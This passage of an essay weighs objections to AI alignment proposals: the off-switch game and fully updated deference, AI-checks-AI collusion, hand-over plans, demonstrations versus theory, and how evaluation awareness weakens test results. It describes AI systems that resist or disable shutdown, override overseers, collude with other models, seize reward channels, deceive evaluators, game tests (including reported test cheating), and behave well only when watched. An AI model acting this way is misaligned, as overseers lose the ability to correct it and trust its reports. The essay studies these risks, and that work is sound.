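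| Ability to defeat oversight | Training against takeover in toy settings will not carry over, because the real option appears only when the system can win (*AGI Ruin*) | Partly. MIRI in 2025 called the first systems to deceive evaluators "relatively bad" at it, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face |
| Long-range goals | A system will avoid shutdown, because it cannot reach its goal when it is off (MIRI) | Persistence within a task, up to about a working week. METR's measure does not show whether any goal outlasts the task |
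| Ability to alter itself | An indifferent agent has no reason to keep its shutdown behaviour when it rewrites itself (*Corrigibility*) | Indirectly. METR's researchers reported in 2026 that abilities useful for AI research were improving rapidly, which falls short of a model rewriting itself at will |
| Concepts its overseers lack | People cannot read a system's thoughts if those thoughts do not translate into human terms (*AGI Ruin*) | Unknown. Researchers whom MIRI quotes said in 2024 that the field was far from understanding these networks |

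Some objections, such as the treacherous turn, apply only to a system that has several of these abilities at once.

Critics reasonably answer that the abilities tend to arrive together. MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. Long projects keep running into obstacles, so a system finishes one only if it can anticipate them and keeps going when it meets them. A company that trains systems for long projects will therefore get more persistent systems, whether or not it wanted them. The argument is a reason to expect that long-range goals become more likely as systems improve, though a system can be persistent for a week and still stop when the week's work is done.

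The last column will also soon be out of date. If METR's reported doubling time of 3.6 months held for a year, a horizon of one week would grow to about ten weeks. MIRI adds that the first systems to acquire a dangerous skill will be clumsy at it, which tempts people to dismiss the whole category. So when a proposer answers an objection by saying that the target system lacks some ability, the answer holds only up to a stated level of that ability, and someone has to keep measuring whether the system has passed that level.

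### The off-switch game

Some objections depend on how one quantity compares with another. The shutdown proofs in *Corrigibility* were about agents with a known utility function. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot whose only aim is to do what a human values but which is unsure what that is. The robot moves first. It can act immediately and bypass the human, propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which has a value of zero.

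If the human always judges correctly, waiting is never a mistake, because the human approves the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot strictly prefers to wait as long as it gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. This holds even if the robot is very confident, though the advantage of waiting shrinks as its confidence grows. The result depends on the robot treating the human's use of the switch as evidence about whether the action is good. If the switch went off at random, the robot would learn nothing from it and would never do better by waiting than by choosing for itself.

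But people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. They assume that people err more often when little is at stake. A cruder version with a fixed error rate makes the trade-off easier to see.

Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability *P* and −1 otherwise, and the human misjudges it with probability *e*. If the robot acts at once, it expects

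*P* − (1 − *P*) = 2*P* − 1.

If it waits, it gains 1 when the action is good and the human approves it, loses 1 when the action is bad and the human wrongly approves it, and otherwise gets nothing. It expects

*P*(1 − *e*) − (1 − *P*)*e* = *P* − *e*.

When *P* is above one half, the robot does better by acting than by switching itself off. It therefore waits for the human only if *P* − *e* is greater than 2*P* − 1, so *e* must be below 1 − *P*. At *P* = 0.6 the robot will defer to a human who is wrong almost 40 per cent of the time, but at *P* = 0.99 the human must be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. A human who errs once in ten judgements could therefore switch off only the first robot.

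The robot's chance of being wrong if it acts is 1 − *P*, so the condition means that it defers to anyone who makes fewer mistakes than it expects to make itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's decision depends on just five statistics.

Greater ability will often make a robot more certain, but a weak robot can be certain too. *P* is only the robot's belief and may be wrong. Suppose a robot puts *P* at 0.99 when actions of this kind are good only 60 per cent of the time. It will override a human who errs once in ten, and will average 0.2 per action, whereas deferring would have averaged 0.5. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore lists two conditions for the result, that the robot's uncertainty is well calibrated and that the human's interventions are a sufficiently rational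 signal. Raising the robot's ability can break these conditions, but so can bad calibration in a system less capable than its user.

### Fully updated deference

The off-switch game appears to support a proposal to keep AI systems correctable by making them unsure of their goals. The main objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference, is that the robot becomes less uncertain as it learns about people by watching them, and once it has learned enough, it no longer has a reason to defer.

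This can happen surprisingly early. Take the robot with *P* = 0.6 and a human who errs one time in ten. It proposes the action and the human approves. An approval is nine times as likely for a good action as for a bad one, so the odds rise from 1.5 to 13.5 and *P* rises to about 0.93. The robot would now defer only to someone with an error rate below 7 per cent. If the human has second thoughts and reaches for the switch, the robot treats this as one judgement against and one in favour, which puts *P* back at 0.6, and it prefers to carry on. (This assumes that the human's second judgement is independent of the first and no better informed. A person who has just noticed smoke deserves more weight.)

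A robot that is still uncertain may also prefer to disable its switch, if it can get the same information elsewhere and learn before it decides. *The Veto Variable* notes that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues flagged this possibility themselves. If the robot could judge the action with an error rate of *d* after studying people without interruption, then by the same arithmetic as before, this plan is worth *P* − *d*. At *P* = 0.6, with a human who errs one time in ten, waiting for the human is worth 0.5. If *d* is 0.02, disabling the switch and learning is worth 0.58, so the robot resists even though it is still quite unsure what people want. The robot leaves the switch alone if *d* is 0.3, because the plan is then worth 0.3.

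Those figures assume that disabling the switch carries no penalty and always works. If a failed attempt ended with the robot switched off, the robot with *d* = 0.02 would need a better than 86 per cent chance of success to prefer disabling the switch. So the objection applies only when the system can learn what people want more accurately than they can judge its actions, and has a good chance of getting round the switch. A system that meets both conditions is a counterexample to the claim that uncertainty alone will keep an AI correctable at any level of ability. The original result still holds for a system that meets neither, as long as it is well calibrated and is trying to do what people value.

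There is some dispute about how bad it would be for the robot to stop deferring to people. If it has correctly learned what they value, then by their own values they lose nothing when it ignores a mistaken attempt to switch it off. But if its designers left people's actual values off the list of possibilities it started with, evidence cannot correct the omission, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. The robot will grow more confident in some other account of those values, and it will stop deferring when people most need the switch. To rule this out, the designers need a value-learning method that would reach the right answer given unlimited evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about Maria and her cake shows how much this depends on assumptions that observed behaviour cannot supply.

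A defender of the approach can accept this and reply that unlimited evidence is a long way off, and that researchers can keep improving the assumptions in the meantime. That position is sensible for a range of capability, but it would need some evidence that the assumptions will improve as fast as the systems do.

### Assistance games since then

Researchers use the term assistance games for the broader family of models in which a human and a machine share a goal that only the human knows. For years the examples were tiny, so it was unclear whether anyone could build a useful assistant this way. *AssistanceZero* (2025) made a fairly convincing case that they can. Its assistant helps a player build a structure in the video game Minecraft without being told what the structure is, and according to *The Oversight Game* (2025) there are more than 10^400 possibilities. A neural network predicts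 rewards and the player's next moves, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan. These assistants were much more effective than ones trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The experiment tested how well the assistant helps, so it answers an objection about practicality but does not address fully updated deference.

It also needed a model of how people respond to the assistant, and several papers suggest that this is the delicate part. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a robot and a human take turns placing blocks, and what the robot learns from a move depends on how the human chooses moves in general. The robot may learn little about the goal from a block placed to the left if the person is just building, but a lot if the person placed it there to make the goal clear. The same applies to a press of the off switch. The *e* in the calculation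 above is the robot's estimate of human error, so a robot with a poor model of people may defer when it shouldn't or refuse when it should.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats people's preferences about an underlying decision as messages from which the robot works out their utilities. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) then considers people whose preferences are incomplete, like those of Thornley's agent. The robot can then have uncertainty that better evidence about people would not entirely remove.

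*The Oversight Game* drops the reliance on uncertainty. It deals with when to apply human oversight, given that people can check only so much, rather than with inferring what people want. *The Veto Variable* describes another idea, which it credits to Christiano, that training which rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown may make a system stably inclined to accept correction. Fully updated deference does not count against either idea, because neither depends on the system remaining unsure. They are open to other objections. For example, a trained inclination might not survive a large increase in ability.

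### Three uses of a near-term method

How far an objection applies to a method also depends on what people intend to use the method for. The company mentioned earlier, which has a second model check code for planted security holes, is setting one AI to check another. *AGI Ruin* contains a well-known objection to doing this. In its example, a system with a secret goal of making staples designs tiny machines, and a system with a secret goal of making paperclips checks the design. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its work. The checker has to be able to verify that commitment by reasoning about the designer, and Yudkowsky remarks in passing that this excludes human-level intelligences.

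The company might plan to use the second model only below a stated capability, say while neither model programs better than a skilled human. By Yudkowsky's own account, the models could not then bargain over the universe, so the objection does not apply. The company must still measure ability well enough to know when to stop using the second model.

The company might instead use the method only up to a hand-over, when it trusts a system aligned by a near-term method to help align a more capable one. The bargain becomes a threat only once the helpers or their successors can reason about each other's commitments, and by then the company is relying on whatever the helpers produced. So the objection still applies at the hand-over, where the company needs a reason to think that the helpers can deal with it and will do so honestly.

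Finally, the company might claim that a second model will catch planted holes *at any scale*. The objection applies directly to this claim. If two superintelligent systems would make such a bargain, the claim is false as stated, even if nobody builds them for fifty years.

Yudkowsky's chief complaint about capped methods is that they do not help enough. A sponge is safe too, he writes, but building one does not stop a competitor from destroying the world six months later. He thinks someone has to prevent that by using a powerful AI for a sufficiently big task, and that no AI weak enough to be safe could do it. His deliberately exaggerated example of such a task is burning every GPU, the 
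type of chip AI systems run on. This argument is about what humanity needs, and it could be correct even if the second model found every planted hole. It does count against offering a capped method as a complete plan.

### Whether a hand-over can work

Most of the disagreement is therefore about the hand-over. It can succeed only if the near-term method still works on a system capable enough to do the required alignment research.

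Shah and Yudkowsky disagreed about this in a 2021 exchange. Shah pointed out that many methods do not solve the problem but raise the level of intelligence at which it becomes lethal. For example, if a system only describes plans and people carry them out, a harmful plan has to be too complicated for those people to see where it leads. He thought such methods had a real chance of working up to the level needed. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to do better alignment research is dangerous because the work is powerful, however the AI does it, and that asking for a safely weak system to do it is like asking for "nonwet water". On his view, *R* is always above *L*. Shah considered this point a major crux and wished the debate had spent more time on it.

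The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* answers Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book with a more detailed plan. Developers first train agents to carry out machine-learning research projects that would take a human expert twelve months, a length at which people can still check that the agents follow instructions. They then ask these agents to build a system that people can trust with 24-month projects, and so on. Several 12-month agents could jointly grade one 24-month agent. They could also test it on forecasting problems from historical data, where they would have the answers even if they could not have worked them out. In the essay's example, 10,000 copies of a trustworthy researcher running at ten times human speed would do more than 8,000 years of research a month. The essay acknowledges that each line of thought would advance only ten months in that time, which matters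 if the work has to be done in sequence.

Each system only has to align a slightly more capable one, so no single step has to cover the whole gap in capability, but small failures can still add up. If the first system handles projects that would take an expert twelve months, ten doublings lead to projects that would take about a thousand years. If each step independently preserves alignment 95 per cent of the time, all ten succeed about 60 per cent of the time; at 99 per cent, it is about 90 per cent. The chances at each step could improve if better-aligned systems are also better checkers, or worsen if a flaw that one system misses makes the next less likely to look for flaws.

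The book, in a passage the essay quotes, answers that a merely human-level AI could not solve the problem, and that an AI able to exceed humanity's geniuses would be too dangerous to trust. The essay replies that the problem doesn't require a genius, only a system that people can trust with one-year projects. It argues that a system trained to follow instructions on such projects has no apparent reason to disobey on similar ones.

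A commenter on the essay gave such a reason. Claude, Anthropic's model, still cheated on one-hour programming tasks. In programming, people can check whether it altered the tests, but it is much harder to tell whether a proposed change to a successor makes it more obedient or merely better at avoiding oversight. The essay's author replied that people need to oversee only the first system in the chain. That is partly right, but the first system must do alignment research, which is the work the commenter thought people could not check. So the hand-over is unsupported at present. To refute it, a critic would have to show that no system good enough to do the research can still be checked by people. Yudkowsky asserts this in his remark about water but does not show it.

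### Whether alignment carries over to greater ability

*AGI Ruin* makes the most explicit case that *L* must be low. Developers cannot train a system by letting it try lethal actions and marking them as wrong. They have to train it where its mistakes are survivable and hope that what it learned carries over to situations where they aren't. Greater intelligence also gives the system options it never had in training, and some problems may not appear until it has them. Yudkowsky gives a rough estimate of how many will first appear after the system starts deceiving its programmers, which is itself one of these problems. If, knowing nothing else, we guess that deception comes about halfway through the order in which the problems appear, then around half of them will come after it.

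Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early, in the laboratory. Yudkowsky allows that this helps if they foresee all of them, produce them all, and find solutions that still work on the real systems, but he doubts that they will do all this.

Soares also argues that ability will generalise further than alignment. His reason is that training corrects false beliefs, because they lead to wrong predictions, but doesn't correct a bad goal that happens to give good results in every training case. He calls the point where ability generalises and alignment does not the "sharp left turn", and expects it to break many of the alignment properties a system had before. The main evidence is the comparison with evolution that Pope rejected, particularly the invention of contraception. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same case,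 since most people still want children and usually want their own. Because the example supports both readings, it is weak evidence for either.

These arguments apply to proposals that extend from safe conditions to dangerous ones. A capped proposal does not do this if *C* stays close to the training conditions, but few companies would be satisfied with such a limited proposal.

Christiano doubts that messier reasoning would rescue a method that fails on simple reasoning. This seems right when the failure comes from the structure of the problem. In his burglar story, more complex reasoning would hardly supply the missing translation between the system's concepts and human ones. His doubt is less convincing when a method works because the system is weak. A reviewer may catch deliberately planted flaws because the model plants them clumsily, and a story about a model that plants them perfectly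 does not show how well the reviewer does against the clumsy one.

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, published in January 2025, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak expected AI to reach roughly human level within two to four years. He also expected future systems to be, to a significant extent, scaled-up versions of current ones. If so, researchers can develop and test safety methods now, and what they learn from current models will be relevant to later ones. Barak also concludes that a method that shows no sign of working on current models probably won't work on future ones.

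Even if developers improve systems gradually, the systems' behaviour can change suddenly. The agent described earlier would try to seize its reward channel only if its chance of success exceeded 0.9. If that chance rises from 0.88 to 0.92, the agent will start trying, even though its abilities have improved only slightly. Barak's argument is a good reason to study present systems and to expect many lessons to last. But to extend it to the ability to defeat oversight, researchers would have to measure how close a system is to such a threshold and determine whether it has the kind of goal that makes the threshold matter.

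Barak also opposes handing alignment research over to AI, though for very different reasons from Yudkowsky's. He thinks a superhuman AI safety researcher would arrive too late. Abilities improve unevenly and many companies deploy systems as they go, so powerful AI will already be in use throughout society by then. He also doesn't expect a single brilliant idea to solve the problem. Safety will need layers of defence and a lot of infrastructure, some of which people must build beforehand. Even known fixes spread slowly. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a widely used hash function, in 1996, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used it in 2020. He would rather devote a fixed and sufficiently large share of computing power to safety throughout than use AI for safety first and for everything else afterwards.

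### Wentworth's postmortem and the missing theorems

In December 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth published *The Field of AI Alignment*, a postmortem of the field. He compared most of its members to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. In his example, Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), realises that she has made no progress and moves to another field. Bob spends a few months on debate and produces some modest results, so he stays and his funders keep paying him. If this happens across a field, most of the people left will be working on easy problems, whether or not they matter.

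A third researcher, Carol, notices that a tampered sensor makes a problem undetectable in extreme cases. She has no idea where to begin, so she works on something easier and justifies it afterwards, for example by saying that her work is only meant to help with near-term AI, which will then solve the harder problems. Wentworth treats this plan to leave the harder problems to AI largely as a rationalisation.

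He may be right about some people's motives, but whether a method works does not depend on why anyone chose to study it. His account of how researchers are selected applies equally well to easy work that is worthwhile, and he grants that the easy things could turn out to be the right ones. In the postmortem he largely assumes that most of the field is searching in the wrong place, and he refers readers elsewhere for the arguments, including to Soares's essay on how various plans miss the hard part of the problem. The postmortem therefore gives reason to discount a method's popularity as evidence for it, but adds nothing to the technical case against debate.

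Critics disputed that technical case. One replied that Wentworth was far too confident about ELK and debate, because the known objections to them are worst-case arguments and nobody has proved a no-go theorem, which would show that an entire class of methods must fail. Even such a theorem may leave room for methods that work in restricted cases. For example, the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, is hard in general, but restricted versions of it can be solved efficiently. The critic also pointed to published experiments on debate and on training against persistent bad behaviour, which nobody would have run if everyone had considered the objections final. He hoped that an imperfect combination of such methods would be enough for a first generation of AI systems that could help with the rest.

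One later reviewer of the postmortem thought that much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was sensible attention to problems people can make progress on, and complained about his habit of attributing disagreement to other people's mental failings. Another found the account of flinching away insightful and, if true, very important, but thought that researchers could also do excellent work by following their curiosity without aiming at the whole problem.

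The critics are right that the ELK counterexamples and the general doubts about debate are not no-go theorems. But the lack of such a theorem is not evidence that the methods work, and a hand-over requires evidence that they work up to the level of ability at which the helpers take over. Carol can fairly say that her work is for near-term AI if she also says at what level of ability it stops working. If she is counting on later systems to do the rest, she needs some reason to think they will be able to do it before they pass that level.

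## The demand for a demonstration

Wentworth's critics pointed out that nobody had proved a no-go theorem against debate or eliciting latent knowledge. People in computer security often ask critics for something more practical, a proof of concept, which demonstrates that the claimed flaw can be exploited. Hackers shorten this to "POC or GTFO", meaning show it working or go away. If alignment researchers applied this rule strictly, they would not yet give credit for most of the classic objections to alignment proposals.

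### What a proof of concept adds

In *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* (2023), the LessWrong author lc recommends the rule to alignment researchers. ("Wordcel" is internet slang for someone whose main talent is for words.) The argument starts with the observation that everyone notices when a large company suffers a ransomware attack, but nobody notices the companies that don't. Similarly, someone who warns of a danger gets credit if it turns out to matter, and people forget the warning if it doesn't, so the safest way to build a reputation is to list everything that could go wrong.

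Suppose a critic predicts 100 flaws and 10 turn out to be real. If people remember every hit but only one miss in five, they will recall 10 hits and 18 misses, and the critic will seem to have been right 36 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent.

Critics also tend to underestimate defenders. According to lc, it is too easy to describe an attack that an ordinary security-aware programmer will believe could work, and most such attacks fail because of small technical details that a defender chose on purpose. Chess players use the term "seeing ghosts" for a similar mistake, in which someone who cannot analyse a position imagines threats that aren't there.

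The post illustrates this with an imaginary conversation about fingerd, a network program from the 1980s. A partygoer who has heard about memory errors warns its developer that an oversized message might overwrite the program's code. The developer promises to be careful and to make the code read-only. Years later most of the internet goes down anyway, because neither of them understood the attack. In a second version, the developer insists on a demonstration. The partygoer spends eight weeks on it, discovers that the original idea was wrong, and builds a working attack on a sample program. A password too long for its 64-byte space overwrites the address where the program will resume, so the program jumps to instructions hidden in the password. The developer can now stop this attack by preventing the computer from running anything stored in the part of memory that holds the password.

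Building the demonstration corrects a mistake that the two characters had not noticed by talking. But in the second version an attacker gets round the new defence, and the internet still goes down. The better remedy was to change the programming language or its compiler so that such memory errors could not occur, and lc says neither character had the security mindset needed to see this. A demonstration is good evidence that a flaw exists, but people may then repair only the flaw they have seen.

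The rule can't apply literally to the worst dangers. A later reviewer of lc's post did not want anyone to build even a proof-of-concept misaligned superintelligence, and suggested the milder rule that critics should either show a demonstration or admit that they are unsure.

In a later LessWrong discussion, a commenter distinguished two situations that the slogan tends to conflate. If a critic says that a program has a particular vulnerability, its developer can reasonably ask to see an exploit. But if the developer claims to be 99.99999 per cent sure that the program has no critical vulnerabilities, the critic can reject that confidence without finding one. Any vulnerability the critic names then only illustrates what the developer might have missed.

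Another commenter replied that people distrust such claims about software because so many have failed. Even the richest software companies issue security patches every month, the commenter said, but nobody could point to a comparable record of failed claims about AI. The response was that waiting for years of experience with unaligned superhuman systems would be a bad plan, and that software, rockets and existing neural networks already provide many examples of unseen errors.

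In browser security, a record of past exploits can take the place of a demonstration. Mozilla's developers fixed some Firefox crashes as security problems because a few showed signs of memory corruption, and they presumed that someone could exploit at least some of them. They had no exploit, but the industry had seen very many that used similar errors. Alignment researchers have no such shared record, so a critic who says that a proposal resembles earlier failures has to do more to show that the resemblance matters.

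### A break accepted before the machine exists

Cryptographers would have been wrong to insist on a demonstrated threat before working on encryption that could resist quantum computers. Another commenter in that discussion noted that they were already holding a conference on the subject by 2006, when the best demonstration of quantum computing was factoring 15 into 3 and 5.

The encryption at risk includes RSA, whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring a large public number *N* into two primes. Peter Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, uses the remainders left when successive powers of another number *g* are divided by *N*. These remainders repeat after a fixed number of steps. A quantum computer can find the length of this cycle efficiently by working on many exponents at once, and ordinary arithmetic can then usually use that length to find the factors of *N*.

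Researchers have been estimating how large a machine this would take ever since. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and a colleague estimated that a computer with 20 million noisy qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, could factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in eight hours. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, Gidney (2025) lowered the estimate to under a million qubits, with a running time of under a week. Both estimates make the same assumptions about the hardware, including an error in one of every 1,000 operations.

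Estimates for other kinds of hardware are lower still. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) estimates that a machine using 26,000 individual atoms as qubits might break P-256, another common public-key method, in a few days, but RSA-2048 would take 10 to 100 times longer. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take about 23,000 qubits and 3.14 days. Cat qubits are superconducting devices meant to suppress one of the two main types of error, and the estimate assumes that this type never occurs.

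Nobody is known to have a machine that could do this. According to the paper on atomic qubits, today's most advanced processors have a few hundred qubits at most. Yet the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will deprecate RSA and similar methods after 2030 and disallow them under its standards after 2035 (Help Net Security, *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*, 2026). People may still use a deprecated method but must weigh the risk. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacements. The most sensitive federal systems must replace their methods of agreeing on secret keys by the end of 2030 and their digital signatures by the end of 2031. Google has set a target of 2029, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses*.

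People act on this theoretical break partly because someone has written out the whole attack. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) states it as a theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, with an explicit probability of success and a count of the qubits and operations needed. Researchers can also test the steps on small numbers. In *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, Sharma and Lau (2026) proposed a circuit that needs fewer resources, simulated it on complete problems of 32 to 330 bits, and checked the answers. They then required that their method of projecting resources from samples match a full 330-bit run to within 1 per cent before applying it to RSA-2048.

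The attack also has a measurable threshold, which has fallen a long way as circuits and error correction have improved, but people can always compare the latest estimates with the best machine. The attack's scope is just as clear, and nobody took Shor's algorithm as a refutation of encryption in general. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* notes that NIST believes its approved symmetric methods, in which both sides already share a secret key, will remain secure if they offer at least 128 bits of security today.

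Finally, replacing RSA takes a long time, and NIST says earlier transitions took 10 to 20 years. An attacker can also record encrypted messages now and read them once the machine exists. Suppose a hospital needs ten years to replace RSA and must keep its records secret for fifteen. A record it encrypts just before the switch must stay secret until year 25, so the hospital can safely delay only if it is confident that nobody will have the machine by then. If it waited for a demonstration before starting, an attacker with the machine could read records that still had to be secret.

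### Which alignment objections resemble the quantum threat

Alignment objections vary a good deal in how closely they match this case.

| Objection | Is the attack fully specified? | Can anyone measure the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| A reward-maximiser will seize its reward channel | Yes, for an agent like AIXI in a defined environment | Only if someone can measure its chance of success and establish that it pursues reward |
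| An indifferent agent will not preserve its shutdown behaviour | Yes, for the agent in *Corrigibility* | Partly. People can test whether a system builds other agents, but not easily whether it maximises a fixed utility function |
| An uncertain robot will stop deferring once it has learned enough | Yes, in the off-switch game | Partly, by comparing the robot's errors with the human's |
| A reporter will say what people would believe instead of what is true | As a training problem, but not as a prediction about real networks | No threshold has been given |
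| A system will behave well until it can defeat its overseers | In outline only | Partly, by testing whether it can get past particular safeguards |

The objections at the top of the table come with proofs, but it is hard to tell whether a language model is the kind of agent these objections describe. RSA does not raise this difficulty, because we know which systems use it. The last objection plainly concerns real systems, but its supporters have not specified how a particular system would acquire the bad goal, hide it and succeed.

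Arbital's page on foreseeable difficulties records a similar complaint, that theorists have often not modelled such problems explicitly. For example, nobody had clearly described a level of ability at which our poor understanding of how a system reasons about itself would lead to catastrophe. Such a description would give people a reason to think the problem is critical and help them work out what the problem is, as Gidney's estimate does for RSA.

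The replacement time also differs. NIST published the first replacements for RSA in August 2024, so most of the remaining work is to install them. A company could probably change how it trains its next model much faster than a government can replace its encryption, but only if it had a better method. A critic who says that people must act before any demonstration therefore needs to argue that finding a better method will take longer than the warning period. That is plausible, but nobody can yet estimate either length of time nearly as precisely as the qubit counts.

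### The case against relying on tests

Critics who argue from theory doubt that tests could settle the matter even if everyone agreed to run them. Arbital argues that the treacherous turn would make it fatal to press ahead blindly with experiments, and that anyone who insists on experiment regardless has refused to look at the analysis.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), Wentworth extends this into a general argument about trial and error. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. If that process works for AI, he argues, humanity will probably survive anyway, so people who want to reduce the risk should focus on cases where it fails. He lists sudden jumps in ability and deliberate deception as well-known ways it could fail, but thinks several others are more robust.

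The simplest objection is that people hide problems from themselves. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers write software that fails silently, and the customers are no better off. Training an AI system on what people approve of can have the same effect, because it rewards the system for mistakes that people systematically overlook. Wentworth stresses that this can happen even with weak systems, so the objection applies to near-term proposals.

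People may also not know what to look for. Someone might ask an AI system for a cheap fusion generator, build it, find that it works and publish the plans without asking whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Consulting another AI may not help. Wentworth describes a medieval lord watching an enemy prepare gunpowder from dung, coal and brimstone. If one AI tells the lord that the powder will explode and another says that the enemy is performing a ceremony to see from afar, he doesn't know enough to judge between them. He could mix the powder himself, but only by following instructions he doesn't understand from an AI he may not trust. Some failures take too long to appear in a demonstration. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and no short laboratory test would have revealed the harm it did to people over decades.

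Wentworth's last reason, which he takes from Christiano, is that trial and error works on what people can measure. A campaigner can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice. Helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for her is harder, because a test of whether he feels helped will also reward persuasion.

All of these are good reasons to distrust a particular test. But Wentworth's advice about where to concentrate also assumes that research is unlikely to make the difference between trial and error failing and working. One commenter objected that trial and error could be more or less effective, rather than simply working or failing, and that research might improve it just enough. Wentworth replied that he thought this middle ground was very small. He thought trial and error would almost certainly fail, and that if he was wrong, ordinary commercial pressure would probably provide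 enough of it. They disagreed about probabilities, which the examples of the executive and the medieval lord can't settle.

### Whether trial and error knowably fails

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, published in October 2025, replies to Wentworth but accepts most of his argument. Its author, who had proposed training AI systems to be corrigible above all else, also expects trial and error to fail and thinks trying to build a corrigible superintelligence would be reckless. The two disagree about whether people can know in advance that trial and error will fail.

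The essay imagines a system called Yunna, roughly as capable as a thousand very clever people working together at high speed. Her makers have trained her to accept correction, but imperfectly. They control how many copies run, read her reasoning, inspect her network and set traps for her. The author merges Wentworth's reasons into sudden jumps in ability, deception and confusion about what corrigibility means, and puts the chance that each leads to doom at 25, 50 and 70 per cent. If the dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is

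0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.11.

The author offers these numbers only as thinking aloud, and they assume that the dangers are independent. The chance of success could be as high as 30 per cent if the dangers tend to occur together, or close to zero if they tend to occur separately. An 11 per cent chance of success would be a terrible risk to take with humanity's future, but it shows why someone might consider the approach very poor without considering it refuted.

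In the comments, Wentworth objected that training on corrigible-looking behaviour selects only for how the outputs look. A system might learn to write as though it were searching its own mind for dangerous plans, which could be easier than actually searching. The author compared this with teaching algebra. A student who gives the right answers might be cheating or reading the teacher's face, but the teacher can look for devices, leave the room and set harder questions. If the student keeps answering correctly, at some point it becomes reasonable to say that the student knows algebra. The author admitted that goals are harder to test than abilities, and harder still when the system knows it is being watched, but argued that each test provides some evidence.

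Wentworth denied even this. He thinks that people who measure something easy in place of something hard usually misunderstand how the two are related, so the easy measurement is as likely to change their minds in the wrong direction as in the right one. He thinks they would do better to ignore it.

Christiano drew a related distinction in answer to Yudkowsky. He agreed that people must get alignment right on the first *critical* try, where failure would be fatal, but not that they could learn nothing from experiments and failures before then. He complained that Yudkowsky often moved from one claim to the other. Researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures to study, and current tools fall short of existing standards for understanding networks, so researchers can tell whether they are making progress. He thought it would be much harder to get institutions to act, because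 a company can ignore these problems and build the dangerous system anyway.

Bridge engineers cannot wait for the finished bridge to collapse to learn whether its design is sound. They can load-test its parts instead, because they have a theory of how forces in the parts combine. Sharma and Lau's projections likewise rest on the structure of the circuit. An alignment researcher also needs a reason to expect a result to carry over, as well as a test for the right failure. The fusion generator would have failed a test for whether it made a bomb, but no one thought to run that test. Theorists can help find both the reason and the test.

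### What a passed test is worth

Much of this dispute can be put as a question about one number, which is how often a *misaligned* system would pass the test. Suppose researchers believe with probability 0.7 that a system is aligned, and that an aligned system would pass 99 per cent of the time. If a misaligned system would pass 95 per cent of the time, then after a pass the probability that the system is aligned is

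(0.7 × 0.99) / (0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 0.71.

They have learned almost nothing from the pass. If a misaligned system would pass only 20 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives 0.92, and the test was well worth running.

In this example a pass can hardly be bad news, though Wentworth's coin flip suggests it might be. Even if misaligned systems passed every time, the probability would fall only from 0.7 to 0.698, because aligned systems nearly always pass as well. The greater risk is that researchers assume misaligned systems pass 20 per cent of the time when the true figure is 95 per cent, and become far too confident.

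A failed test is much more informative than a passed one. With the 95 per cent figure, a failure reduces the probability of alignment from 0.7 to 0.32, since a misaligned system is five times as likely to fail. With the 20 per cent figure, it falls to about 0.03. So failing a test can be good evidence against a proposal even when passing it would be almost no evidence in favour. This supports lc's respect for demonstrations, but it also means that the lack of one isn't much of a defence for a proposal.

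Repeating the test ten times, with a pass each time, would raise the probability to 0.78 at the 95 per cent figure if the passes were independent. But if a misaligned system passes because it recognises that it is being tested, it will probably recognise all ten tests, and the last nine passes will add very little.

Suppose a misaligned system always passes when it recognises a test and passes 20 per cent of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises half of all tests, it will pass 60 per cent of them, and a pass raises the researchers' probability to 0.79. To reach the 95 per cent figure, it would have to recognise about 94 per cent of tests. How well current models recognise tests therefore matters a great deal.

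Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, say that the most advanced language models can often tell when someone is evaluating them. They gave models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use and measured how reliably the models distinguished the two. The results depend heavily on the method, so there is no single recognition rate to put into the calculation. The choice of model for producing the ordinary transcripts accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in results and could change which model ranked as most aware. A prompt that drew out the ability well in one model could leave another performing little better than chance.

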